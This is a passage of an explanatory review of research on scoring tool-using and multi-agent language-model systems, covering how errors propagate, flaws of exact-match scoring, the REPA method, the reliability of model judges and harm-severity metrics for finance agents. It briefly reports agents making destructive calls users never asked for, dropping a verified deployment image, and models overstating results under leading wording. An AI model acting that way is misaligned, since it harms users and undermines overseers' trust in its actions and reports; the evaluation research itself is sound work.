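If $p$ is 0.9 at every step, the chance of reaching step 6 without a mistake is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, and the loss is about 0.41. If a test allowed recovery, and a model got back on track 20% of the time at each step after a mistake, its loss at step 6 would be about 0.28. The same model would still have a loss of about 0.41 under exact matching against hidden values.

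The measured losses are close to what this formula predicts. For allam-2-7b in six-call chains, setting $p$ to 0.475 at every step predicts an average $g$ of 0.149, and the measured value was 0.150. The match is rougher for llama-3.1-8b, with 0.215 predicted and 0.179 measured, perhaps because its accuracy varied from step to step. The paper's main finding is that small models lose roughly 70% of their ability to their own earlier mistakes. These chains do end in wrong values, but the 70% figure mostly follows from how often the models pick the wrong tool when their history is clean. It doesn't show that a mistake makes them worse at the next call.

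One of the paper's supporting checks has the same weakness. The researchers compared how likely a call was to be correct after a correct call and after a wrong one, and took the positive difference as confirmation that errors propagate. Since the chance of a correct call after a wrong one is always zero here, the difference would be positive for any model that ever got two calls right in a row.

They also show that an analyst could easily miss the problem. When they fitted a statistical model with severity and recovery as unknowns, it gave severity estimates of 0.92 (interval 0.84 to 0.99) and 0.73 (0.64 to 0.83), although the correct value is exactly 1. The software's usual checks found nothing wrong, because they test how thoroughly the fitting procedure has explored the possible answers and not whether the data can identify the right one.

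### Scoring from the number the model has

Noorain and colleagues propose to fix this by crediting any call that continues correctly from the number the model actually has, even when that number isn't in the reference chain. In the example, a model with 1,044 would get credit for picking the tool for even numbers and sending it 1,044.

The researchers had saved the models' responses, so they could apply the new rule without rerunning any model. They confirmed that steps with a clean history scored the same under both rules, at 0.658. The severity parameter fell from 1 to 0.149 for llama-3.1-8b (89% interval 0.021 to 0.268) and to 0.316 for allam-2-7b (0.066 to 0.503). A value of 0.149 means an earlier mistake lowers the chance of a correct call by about 15%, for example from 60% to 51%.

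Both intervals exclude zero, so mistakes seem to make these models somewhat worse at later calls. But the estimates are weak. Steps that follow a mistake come later in the chain, and the formula doesn't adjust for position, so longer histories may explain some of the difference. Allam-2-7b is also a poor subject because it picked the tool for even numbers more often when the number was odd, so it wasn't really doing the task. A correct argument only required copying a number from the previous turn, and a harder task might give a different result.

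An earlier experiment isolated the effect of past mistakes more cleanly by inserting them deliberately. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. As in the remedy above, their "turn accuracy" counts an update as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. They then wrote false totals into the history at chosen rates and measured accuracy at turn 100.

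When models answered without reasoning first, their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, even for those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3. The accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. How much a past mistake lowers accuracy therefore depends a lot on the kind of model, and estimates from two small models are a poor guide to the reasoning models that many agents now use.

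Scoring from the current state also has drawbacks. Two models at the same step may have different numbers and therefore different correct calls, so their scores are harder to compare. The evaluator has to work out the right call for every state a model might reach, which is easy with an even-or-odd rule but much harder when the agent handles customer complaints. A high score no longer means that the task succeeded. For these reasons, Noorain and colleagues report both scores and keep the exact-match figure as their main one.

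The last of these drawbacks is the most serious for safety. If the expense agent with the false exchange rate makes the four calls that depend on the rate correctly given the false figure, it gets full marks for them, but the employee still receives the wrong amount. The new score would show that the fault didn't make the agent worse at its job, but it wouldn't show the damage. It also wouldn't measure recovery, because the rule rewards continuing from a wrong value and gives no credit for noticing it.

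Tests of dialogue systems had a milder version of the problem before tool-using agents were common. These systems keep a running list of what a user has asked for, such as a hotel room for four people for two nights, and the standard score counts a turn as correct only if the whole list is right. An early error therefore tends to count against every later turn. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) examined 642 dialogues and found that in all but 59 the score stayed at zero after the first mistake.

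Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, proposed partial credit as a compromise. If a turn is correct in itself and the last error was $x$ turns ago, it earns

$$1 - e^{-\lambda x}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first turn after an error scores 0.39 and the second 0.63. A $\lambda$ of zero gives exact matching, and a very large $\lambda$ gives full credit to every turn that is correct in itself. In one six-turn conversation, the exact score was 33% and the flexible score 46%. The evaluator must choose $\lambda$, though, and Dey and colleagues suggest that a train booking may need a stricter value than a question about tourist sights.

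### Five models and one kind of task

The impossibility argument rests on logic, so the study's small sample limits only the measured values. Noorain and colleagues planned to test six open-weight models on a free hosting service, but one used up its daily allowance in pilot runs and completed no tasks. The other five completed between 49 and 273 chains each. Llama-3.1-8b and allam-2-7b account for 845 of the 869 steps that followed a mistake.

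The other three models got nearly everything right with a clean history. Qwen3.6-27b made no mistakes in the 298 steps of its own runs, so its severity parameter is undefined. Reporting it as zero would suggest, without evidence, that mistakes don't harm this model.

Six of Llama-3.3-70b's seven mistakes in four-call chains fell on the last call, where they had no later calls to affect, so the model seemed immune to propagation. In six-call chains it had a loss of 0.190 (interval 0.062 to 0.345), based on just 12 chains. Short chains therefore understate propagation, and the researchers recommend reporting the share of mistakes that fall on the final step.

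The tasks were also narrow. All 389 mistakes that models made with a clean history were wrong choices of tool, whereas other tests have found that stronger models often pass on a wrong or outdated value. The researchers also designed a control task with a fixed order of tools and a version with harder arguments, but didn't run either at scale.

### Which benchmarks the result reaches

The paper's results section extends the finding to tests that compare calls or their outputs with a reference in general, but its limitations section leaves open whether the finding holds only for synthetic tasks with hidden constants. Other benchmarks support an intermediate claim, that exact matching rules out recovery only if the agent also cannot get the right value back after a mistake.

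The FuncBenchGen benchmark in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) has very similar tasks, which makes the difference clear. It also uses chains of functions with hidden values, and a function that receives a wrong input returns a random number without warning. But the agent can make up to twice the minimum number of calls, and the benchmark scores only the final value. An agent that suspects a bad number can call the earlier function again with the right input and return to the correct path, though the final score doesn't show how often agents do this. Reminding GPT-5 of the earlier values at each step raised its success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%, so many of its failures came from losing track of values it had already seen.

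The result also doesn't carry over directly to *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The test compares the final database with a goal state, so an agent can look up the wrong order, notice and look up the right one without affecting its score. Some errors are permanent, because the rules allow an agent to exchange items from a delivered order only once. If it exchanges the wrong item, it can't reach the goal state. A real shop might have the same restriction, so the score should count this failure to recover.

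The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used ranking of models by tool use, has nearly the opposite problem in its multi-turn tests. For *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) read the code of BFCL's checker. After each turn, the checker compares the state of the simulated services with the reference and checks that the agent's results include the reference results. Extra calls don't lower the score. An agent that creates the wrong file, deletes it and creates the right one before the turn ends can pass with the same score as an agent that made no mistake. The official score doesn't record the recovery or any harm done along the way. When Kovalenko and Redchych penalised destructive calls that the user hadn't asked for, the top-ranked of 11 open models lost 14.5 points.

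BFCL's older tests compare a single predicted call with a reference. Noorain and colleagues include this kind of matching in their broader claim, but an agent that makes only one call has no later step in which to recover from an error.

Researchers can still measure recovery on BFCL from the logs. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) defines recovery as the chance of eventual success in runs with at least one execution error, and reports that smaller models do markedly worse. This definition covers errors that the tool reports, but it would miss the silent errors in the hidden-constant chains, where every wrong call runs normally.

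In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 results from four families of tool-use benchmarks, including BFCL, and found that the official verdict was wrong in 92 of them. The paper's own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, gives an agent a limited chance to repair a failed call. It records success on the first attempt separately from success after repair, so a corrected mistake doesn't count as a clean run or a failure.

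Errors also spread in less artificial tasks. *RSure-Agent* (2026) studied agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. At least 22.7% of the tasks that relied on tool results contained a wrong result even though the tool had run successfully, and the error propagated in at least 82.0% of those tasks. Making the agent check the evidence behind a result before accepting it reduced the propagation rate by 21 to 26 percentage points. The exact-match score in the hidden-constant chains could not have reflected any such improvement after a mistake.

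Scoring rules other than exact matching can also hide whether agents recover. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined one such measure in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*. It restarts an agent from a failed state several times and checks whether the same recovery action comes out best each time. If every action fails, they all tie for best, so the runs agree. For one GPT-5.6 model, agreement was 85.4%, but the chosen actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues also prove that two actions with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of winners as two with rates of 20% and 10%.

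Nobody appears to have published a replication of the hidden-constant study or a response to it yet. Noorain and colleagues suggest next running their two arms on tasks like those in BFCL or τ-bench, where an agent can sometimes find the right value again.

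## Predicting how an error spreads between agents

Exact matching can only mark a later step right or wrong. To follow an error through a group of agents, an evaluator needs a graded score that shows whether each agent amplifies or reduces the error it receives. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed such a score for teams of language models that answer questions together. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), measures how each agent responds to a false input and combines the measurements to predict how much the team's final answer will change. REPA resembles the cascading impact score in the June 2025 proposal, except that the agents pass each other text instead of tool results.

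### The same question with and without an error

Yu and colleagues run each question through the same team of agents twice and insert an error in one of the runs, for example by having a language model change only a date or a name in the text. A model judge then compares each agent's input across the two runs, followed by its output. It scores each difference from 0 to 1 on four channels: factual errors, hallucination (invented content), faithfulness to the sources and relevance to the task.

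Suppose an agent reads in the clean run that a bridge opened in 1932, and in the run with the error that it opened in 1952. If the agent writes the same summary both times, its input difference is above zero and its output difference is zero, so the error stopped at that agent.

The pairing matters because language models often make mistakes on their own, so a wrong final answer may have nothing to do with the inserted error. But the clean run can also be wrong. If the team gives a different wrong answer in each run, the difference is large even though the team did no worse. The score therefore measures change, and the judge grades the severity of errors separately.

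### From one agent to the whole team

REPA treats each turn an agent takes as a separate point in a network, so two agents that exchange three messages each become six points in order. For each turn $v$ there are two equations:

$$x_v^{\text{in}} = A_v f_v, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = M_v\, x_v^{\text{in}}.$$

- $f_v$ lists the differences that could reach the agent: the inserted error, if the agent sees it directly, and the output differences of every agent whose messages it reads.
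- $A_v$ holds the weights that turn this list into $x_v^{\text{in}}$, the difference in what the agent receives.
- $M_v$ is the agent's response, which turns the input difference into $x_v^{\text{out}}$, the difference in what it writes. With a single channel, a value below 1 means the agent weakens the error (attenuation) and a value above 1 means it strengthens it (amplification).

With four channels, each $x$ is a list of four numbers, and $A_v$ and $M_v$ are tables of multipliers. A factual error in the input can then also predict invented content in the output.

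The researchers estimate the multipliers from paired runs on a set of training questions. For $M_v$, they choose the values that minimise

$$\sum \lVert x_v^{\text{out}} - M_v x_v^{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M_v \rVert^2.$$

The first term adds up the squared gaps between the measured and predicted outputs. The second, with $\lambda = 0.1$, penalises large multipliers so that a few odd runs can't produce extreme values. $A_v$ is fitted in the same way, and neither table can contain negative multipliers.

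To predict a new run, REPA needs only the difference at the source and the order in which the agents read each other. It calculates the first agent's output difference, passes it to the next agent and continues to the end. In one formula:

$$\hat{y} = C\,(I + W + W^2 + \dots + W^L)\,M B z.$$

The predicted difference in the final answer, $\hat{y}$, is the sum over all the routes by which the error can reach it. From right to left, $z$ is the difference at the source, $B$ contains the weights with which agents receive it directly, and $M$ applies those agents' responses. $W$ carries a difference over one link and through the next agent's response, so $W^2$ covers two links, and $L$ is the number of links in the longest path. $I$ leaves the difference unchanged, for when the agent that saw the error also writes the final answer. $C$ picks out the final answer.

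Take a chain of three agents and a single channel. A source error of 0.6 enters agent 1, which passes on half of it. Agent 2 multiplies what it receives by 1.2, and agent 3 by 0.8:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30, \qquad 0.30 \times 1.2 = 0.36, \qquad 0.36 \times 0.8 = 0.288.$$

Now let agent 3 also read agent 1's message, with a weight of 0.4. The final error becomes

$$0.8 \times (0.36 + 0.4 \times 0.30) = 0.8 \times (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.384.$$

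The agents respond exactly as before, but the error in the final answer is a third larger because it reaches agent 3 by two routes.

An extra link could also lower the final error. If having two messages to compare made agent 3 give agent 2's message only half its former weight, agent 3's input would be 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30 and the final error would be 0.24, less than in the original chain. Yu and colleagues fit the multipliers separately for each workflow, so their experiments don't show whether an agent keeps the same multipliers when someone rewires the team. A company that used REPA would probably have to repeat the paired runs after each redesign, and the researchers measure 100 questions by default.

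The linear form is also an approximation, since it can predict errors above the top of the judge's scale. Three agents in a row, each with a multiplier of 1.2, would turn a source error of 0.6 into 1.04.

### How well the predictions held up

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three open-weight Qwen models and six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers each require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared REPA with three simpler methods that predict the final difference directly from the source difference. The strongest of these, direct regression, fits one table of multipliers for the whole team.

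The main test was whether a method correctly ranked the experimental conditions by how strongly errors spread. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Rank correlation: REPA | Direct regression | Average error: REPA | Direct regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

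REPA's mean rank correlation is 0.84, against 0.47 for direct regression. Its average error in predicting the size of the effect is about 0.23, which is only 0.02 to 0.03 smaller than direct regression's and more than twice the 0.096 that the extra link added in the example above. REPA is therefore better suited to identifying the set-up where errors spread most than to estimating how far they will spread.

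REPA's advantage in ranking may come partly from its formula including the point where the error entered. Direct regression pools all the entry points, so it makes the same prediction for a given source difference whether one agent saw the error or all of them did. A fairer comparison would fit a separate regression for each entry point.

To cover more subjects, the researchers built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten settings. Three are existing question sets, including HotpotQA, and seven are subjects such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each setting has 100 questions for fitting, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Across the ten settings, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the average error was 0.29. DNA had a rank correlation of 0.93 and an average error of 0.02. Photosynthesis had a rank correlation of 0.82 but an average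 error of 0.39, so a good ranking in a new subject doesn't guarantee that the predicted sizes are right.

Yu and colleagues also used REPA's estimates to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Compared with giving the documents to every agent, it used only 55–60% as many tokens, and accuracy was 2 points lower on Qwen3.5-9B, more clearly lower on Qwen2.5-14B and 4 points higher on Qwen3.5-122B.

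These retrieval runs contained no inserted errors, so the 19-point gain reflects better ordinary question answering, not recovery from a fault. The comparison also lacks a run that gave the documents to a randomly chosen agent, so it is hard to tell how much REPA's choice of agent contributed.

A repair experiment did compare REPA with a random choice. The researchers disabled one or two agents and let each method pick one to restore. Accuracy was about 17% with the fault, 31% after restoring the agent REPA picked and 32% without the fault. The other methods, including the random choice, did less well. However, a disabled agent produced only a notice that its answer was unavailable, which is much easier to trace than a plausible falsehood.

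### Where an error enters and where messages meet

The accuracy results from the same study suggest that a single misled agent often does little damage. When every agent that read the shared input received the false version, accuracy averaged over the six workflows fell by 16–27 points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2–4 points. Only the second figure isolates spread between agents, because in the first case the agents got the error directly.

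The drop in accuracy under shared exposure also varied a lot between workflows. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. The workflows differ in their role instructions and call patterns as well as their links, so the links may not explain the whole gap.

A team of agents can also fail by losing correct information. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents preparing a software release. The first passes on the name of a verified software image, but the second names a different one. The third then writes a valid deployment file that passes every check on the outcome but leaves out the verified image.

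Mazumder and colleagues measured how information is lost between agents by giving one agent a unique marker, such as the name of a data source, and recording how deep into the team it travelled. They used 232 tasks and four fairly small models. With GPT-4.1 mini, the marker travelled 96–100% of the possible depth when agents could reach each other directly, 78% in a branching tree and 50% where branches converged on one agent. Across the four models, the arrangement of agents explained 7–40% of the variation in how far the marker travelled. Each step in a converging arrangement lost the marker 1.6 to 5 times as often as a step in a simple chain. The researchers found many cases in which an agent merging several messages dropped information that appeared in only one of them.

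Mazumder and colleagues found a weaker pattern for false beliefs. When they gave one agent a false statement, the share of later responses that endorsed or relied on it ranged from 17.7% (GPT-4.1 mini) to 40.3% (Llama 3.1 8B). The arrangement of agents was statistically significantly associated with this spread in only one of the four models. At least in these tasks, the arrangement seems to matter more for whether a safeguard survives than for whether a falsehood spreads. They designed each task for one arrangement, so differences between tasks may explain some of the effect, although it remained when they balanced the sample by subject and difficulty.

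### Chains in which errors shrank

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied errors that models make on their own. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten subjects, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each later agent saw the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split every response into separate claims, scored each claim from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported) and took the average as the response's hallucination score $H$. Their amplification factor compares the last agent with the first:

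$$\text{amplification factor} = \frac{H(\text{last response})}{H(\text{first response})}.$$

A value above 1 means that the errors grew. Both kinds of chain had values below 1.

| | First agent | Last agent | Amplification factor | Fall in factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.837 | 0.004 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.645 | 0.020 |

Each extra agent removes some of the errors it inherits, but factual accuracy fell slightly at the same time. The claim-by-claim results may explain why. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19.4% became less wrong, 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% got worse. Agents deleted another 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases they spoiled or removed a claim that had been true.

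Deleting wrong claims lowers the score without correcting anything. If four of ten claims are wrong, the score is 0.40. If the next agent drops two of the wrong claims and changes nothing else, two of eight are wrong and the score is 0.25. This may improve safety, since nobody can act on a deleted claim, but it shouldn't count as recovery.

A more basic problem is that the amplification factor appears to compare different models as well as different positions in the chain. GPT-5.3's average score across the study, 0.4176, is exactly the average of the two first-agent scores. LLaMA's average, 0.2724, is exactly the score of the last agent in three-agent chains. This suggests that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always third. If LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, the factor would be below 1 even if the agents had never read each other's work.

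Comparing all six possible orders helps to separate the two explanations. GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it went last, compared with about 0.418 when it went first, so reading earlier answers seems to have helped it. But chains that ended with LLaMA did best, at 0.263 and 0.271. Both explanations are probably true, and the headline factor of 0.645 combines their effects.

The study design also included chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, but Jamshidi and colleagues report no figures for either. Their results are therefore hard to compare with REPA's, which concern only planted errors. A team of agents might correct its own vague claims and still pass on a specific false date that someone planted.

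### How reliable the scoring models are

All of these results except the marker test depend at least partly on a language model's judgement. Yu and colleagues checked theirs on 200 pairs of HotpotQA runs. As a reference they used the average of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, each with two differently worded prompts, and compared cheaper judges with it using Lin's concordance coefficient:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}.$$

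Here $x$ is the judge's score and $y$ the reference score, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, variances $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$, and covariance $s_{xy}$. Concordance, unlike ordinary correlation, is lower when the judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient. If the reference scores are 0, 1 and 2 and the judge gives 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1 but the concordance is 0.57.

Agreement was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucination. The two reference models also agreed less with each other on hallucination (0.75) than on factual errors (0.93), so the lower score is partly because hallucination is harder to define. Source faithfulness was even less consistent. The reference contained no human ratings, so the audit can't detect an error that the language models share.

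The audit also doesn't cover the main result. The 0.84 comes from an earlier scoring procedure, in which the judge's instructions included information about the inserted error and a request not to treat it as evidence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring was not fully blind and that the later audit doesn't validate the older scores. The same judge supplied both the source difference and the final difference, so the information could have biased both scores in the same direction and made the predictions look more accurate than they were.

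In *Hallucination Cascade*, changing the scorer moved the final score by 0.066, nearly as much as the 0.073 by which three-agent chains beat two-agent chains. Leaving out the step that splits responses into claims raised the score from 0.272 to 0.338. Jamshidi and colleagues present this as worse performance, but they describe the step as part of the scorer, not the agents.

Mazumder and colleagues compared their judges with people and found 84–89% agreement. An experiment by Gurram (2026) in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* shows that even this kind of check can mislead. Gurram ran the same tasks with and without a wrong argument in the agent's first tool call, for example by changing London to Manchester after the agent had written the call. Because the tools were simulated, a program could recompute the correct results and check the calls, the final state and the values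 in the answer.

When the program scored 1,085 pairs across seven models, the wrong argument raised the error rate by 22.0 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. When a panel of three model judges scored the same pairs, the rise was 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Under a simple text-matching rule, the error rate fell by 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city still contained words from the reference.

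The judges' references described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the answer, so the judges couldn't tell whether a temperature was right, and they marked most answers wrong in both runs. Three human annotators used the same references and disagreed with the program in 18 cases. When Gurram checked those cases against the recomputed results, the program was right in 16, the humans in none, and two were unclear. The judges' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, depending on the judge and the wording of its prompt, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

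Yu and colleagues gave their judge reference material that did contain the facts, so the failure may not apply to REPA. But an evaluator can often measure how far an error spread through tools without using a judge, because a program can compare the arguments and results of tool calls.

Gurram also had to withdraw an earlier measure of propagation, the share of disrupted runs that ended in a wrong answer. The scoring code counted most runs as disrupted only if the answer was wrong, so the share was always 100% under his original scoring rule. Exact matching had similarly determined the result in the hidden-constant chains.

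### From text to tools

Yu and colleagues state that REPA scores measure the response to an inserted error and are not probabilities of failure, so a score of 0.384 doesn't mean the team has a 38.4% chance of failing. The scores don't measure harm either. A completely reworded answer may do no damage, while a single changed digit in an account number can send a payment to a stranger.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list cascading failures among six ways groups of agents go wrong. They treat such a failure as a mechanism that becomes a risk only when combined with its probability and the severity of its consequences. They leave out severity because it depends on where an organisation uses the agents. REPA and *Hallucination Cascade* also describe the mechanism. An evaluator would need more information to apply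 the same approach to an agent that spends money or changes records.

First, the evaluator needs a record of which results each action used. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, point out that the usual chronological log obscures these dependencies, and they convert logs into graphs of tool calls and the data passed between them. Building the links is the hard part. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) uses a cautious rule that connects an earlier output to a later call only if they share a unique web address, file path, file name or similar identifier. In the expense example, the false exchange rate is an ordinary number and the converted total is a new number calculated from it, so the rule would miss the whole route from the exchange rate to the payment. The system would have to record that dependency when it does the conversion.

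A complete graph still wouldn't prove that a false result changed what the agent did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, separates the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that influence it, because a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. To establish influence, the evaluator also needs the paired run, which uses the same task with a correct exchange rate.

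Pairing runs is harder with tools than with text. An agent can't pay the same real invoice in both runs, so the second run needs a simulated payment system. A fault can also change which tools the agent calls, leaving some steps in one run with no counterpart in the other. REPA avoids this problem by using fixed workflows, and Yu and colleagues leave changing workflows and tool use to future research. The graphs in *AgentTrails* might help because they can line up the parts that two different runs share.

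The evaluator must also check that the agent uses its tools at all. In Gurram's experiment, Gemini-2.0-Flash made no tool call in 165 of its 175 runs with the wrong argument, and it got nearly everything wrong with or without that fault. The fault raised its error rate by only 0.6 points, which could be mistaken for resistance.

Finally, each action needs a weight for the harm it can do. Suppose the evaluator gives a wrong payment a weight of 10, a wrong ledger entry 1 and every other call 0. The false exchange rate then scores 11 if the expense agent completes all eight calls, and 1 if someone stops it just before the payment. Stopping it would lower the corrupted ratio only from 5/8 to 4/7.

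## Two attempts to score how much harm a failure does

The weights in the expense example, 10 for a wrong payment and 1 for a wrong ledger entry, were arbitrary. Two research groups have tried to score harm more systematically. One asked language models to rate the risks in financial agents' trajectories from 0 to 100. The other, at Princeton University, sorted broken rules into three grades of severity and gave each grade a fixed weight.

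### A finance audit scored by language models

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Standard Benchmarks Fail*, argue that tests of financial agents reward accuracy and investment returns while overlooking safety. Their alternative is the Safety-Aware Evaluation Agent (SAEA), a model judge that scores the risks in another agent's trajectory. It has ten metrics at three levels:

- **Model level:** invented facts, outdated information, confidence, vulnerability to manipulation, and how clearly the agent explains its decisions.
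- **Workflow level:** error propagation, and sensitivity to the wording of a request.
- **System level:** the effect of late or corrupted data, agreement between text and visual versions of a task, and stress tests with extreme events such as the loss of all outside data.

The error-propagation score most closely resembles the cascading impact score in the June 2025 proposal. The evaluating model checks each step for misreadings and faulty logic, then gives one severity score based on how far the errors spread and how much money they could cost. Chen and colleagues give no formula for combining the two, so a score of 40 could mean that a small error reached every step or that a costly error reached only one.

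The metric for invented facts multiplies a yes-or-no result by an impact weight. An evaluator could use the weight to make a false account balance count for more than a misspelled company name, but Chen and colleagues set it to 1 throughout.

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, reports results for five models on three kinds of task: managing finances (mainly cryptocurrency), running a web shop, and bank or PayPal transactions. The trajectories came from R-Judge, an existing benchmark that labels each one safe or unsafe. The results cover nine of the ten metrics, leaving out the comparison of text and visual versions. These are the average error-propagation scores, where a higher score means more risk:

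| Model | Finance management: safe / unsafe | Web shop: safe / unsafe | Transactions: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 / 21.7 | 10.0 / 30.0 | 25.0 / 15.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 8.3 / 33.9 | 15.0 / 24.5 | 20.0 / 20.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 10.2 / 25.7 | 17.5 / 27.5 | 35.0 / 29.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 / 38.6 | 5.0 / 22.2 | 0.0 / 24.2 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 13.0 / 44.2 | 8.8 / 40.5 | 37.5 / 23.3 |

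Chen and colleagues conclude that SAEA gives safe trajectories lower scores and can therefore assess risk accurately. Safe trajectories did score lower in the first two tasks, but for transactions three of the five models scored them as riskier than unsafe ones. With Claude-3.5-Sonnet, an alarm threshold of 30 would flag the average safe trajectory but not the average unsafe one.

The transaction figures may rest on very little data. All 45 scores for safe trajectories in that task, across the nine metrics, are multiples of 2.5, as one would expect if each score averaged two trajectories that the model had scored in steps of five. With so few trajectories, a single odd judgement could reverse the order.

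Across all nine metrics and three tasks, the safe group scored higher in 21 of 135 comparisons. Ten of the 21 involve the confidence metric, which estimates how certain the agent is. A high value on a safe trajectory may therefore be reasonable, but in the results, a low value on every metric counts as a sign of lower risk.

The paper is also unclear about whose risk the table measures. One part describes the five models as the agents under test, and another as the evaluators inside SAEA. The second description fits the data better, because the trajectories and labels already existed. If that is right, the table compares five evaluators reading the same trajectories, and their average error-propagation scores for the safe transactions ranged from 0 to 37.5. A company that chose a limit using one evaluator couldn't keep that limit after switching to another.

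Current models may do better. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.3% and GPT-5.5 averaged 85.0% on a standard set of tasks that involved auditing a trading system's records, although models still failed easily when the wording encouraged overstated results. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends combining model judges with rule-based checks in finance, partly because general-purpose judges can miss specialist details.

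In the June 2025 revision of their paper, Chen and colleagues audit six models on three tasks and call for a "safety budget" to become a primary measure of success. They also extended the method to teams of agents in *From Tasks to Teams*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The extended version, M-SAEA, uses ten probes and adds a fourth level for interactions between agents. One hazard at that level is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two agents acts first.

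M-SAEA produces risk scores from 0 to 100 with a written explanation. According to the abstract, M-SAEA detected most unsafe trajectories and raised false alarms on only a few safe ones, across six models and the same three kinds of task. These error rates are more useful than the earlier paper's group averages because they show what happens when someone acts on a score. The M-SAEA paper has since appeared in a conference volume as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), *From Tasks to Teams*.

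### Princeton's twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a system must behave repeatably and its failures must stay within limits. It divides reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
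| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults; after changes in data formats and tool interfaces; after rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Calibration (does 80% confidence mean 80% success?); discrimination (is confidence higher on tasks the agent gets right?); Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Compliance with rules; severity of violations |

The framework covers ordinary variation and accidental faults. It leaves out deliberate attacks, so it does not measure an attacker's costs. It also leaves out time to repair, which Rabanser and colleagues regard as a property of the surrounding infrastructure rather than the agent.

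For the safety metrics, a model judge reads each trajectory and lists the rules the agent broke. Princeton University's *Methodology* includes default rules against leaking personal data and taking destructive actions. **Compliance**, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks without a violation, which equals 1 minus the unsafe-action rate described earlier.

The judge also grades each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. **Harm severity** is

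$$S_{\text{harm}} = 1 - \text{average weight over the tasks with a violation}.$$

A score of 1 is best on both metrics, so a high harm-severity score means mild violations. The overall safety score is 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average weight:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}}).$$

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in four of 100 tasks, three times with low severity and once with high. Its compliance is 0.96. The average weight of the four violations is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.4375, so its harm score is about 0.56 and its safety score about 0.98.

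Now suppose the developer fixes the three minor violations. Compliance and the safety score both rise to 0.99, but the harm score falls from 0.56 to 0 because the only remaining violation is severe. Judged by the harm score alone, the agent would seem less safe when it is actually safer, so the score is only meaningful alongside compliance.

**Fault robustness** compares accuracy with and without injected faults:

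$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with faults}}{\text{accuracy without faults}},\ 1\right).$$

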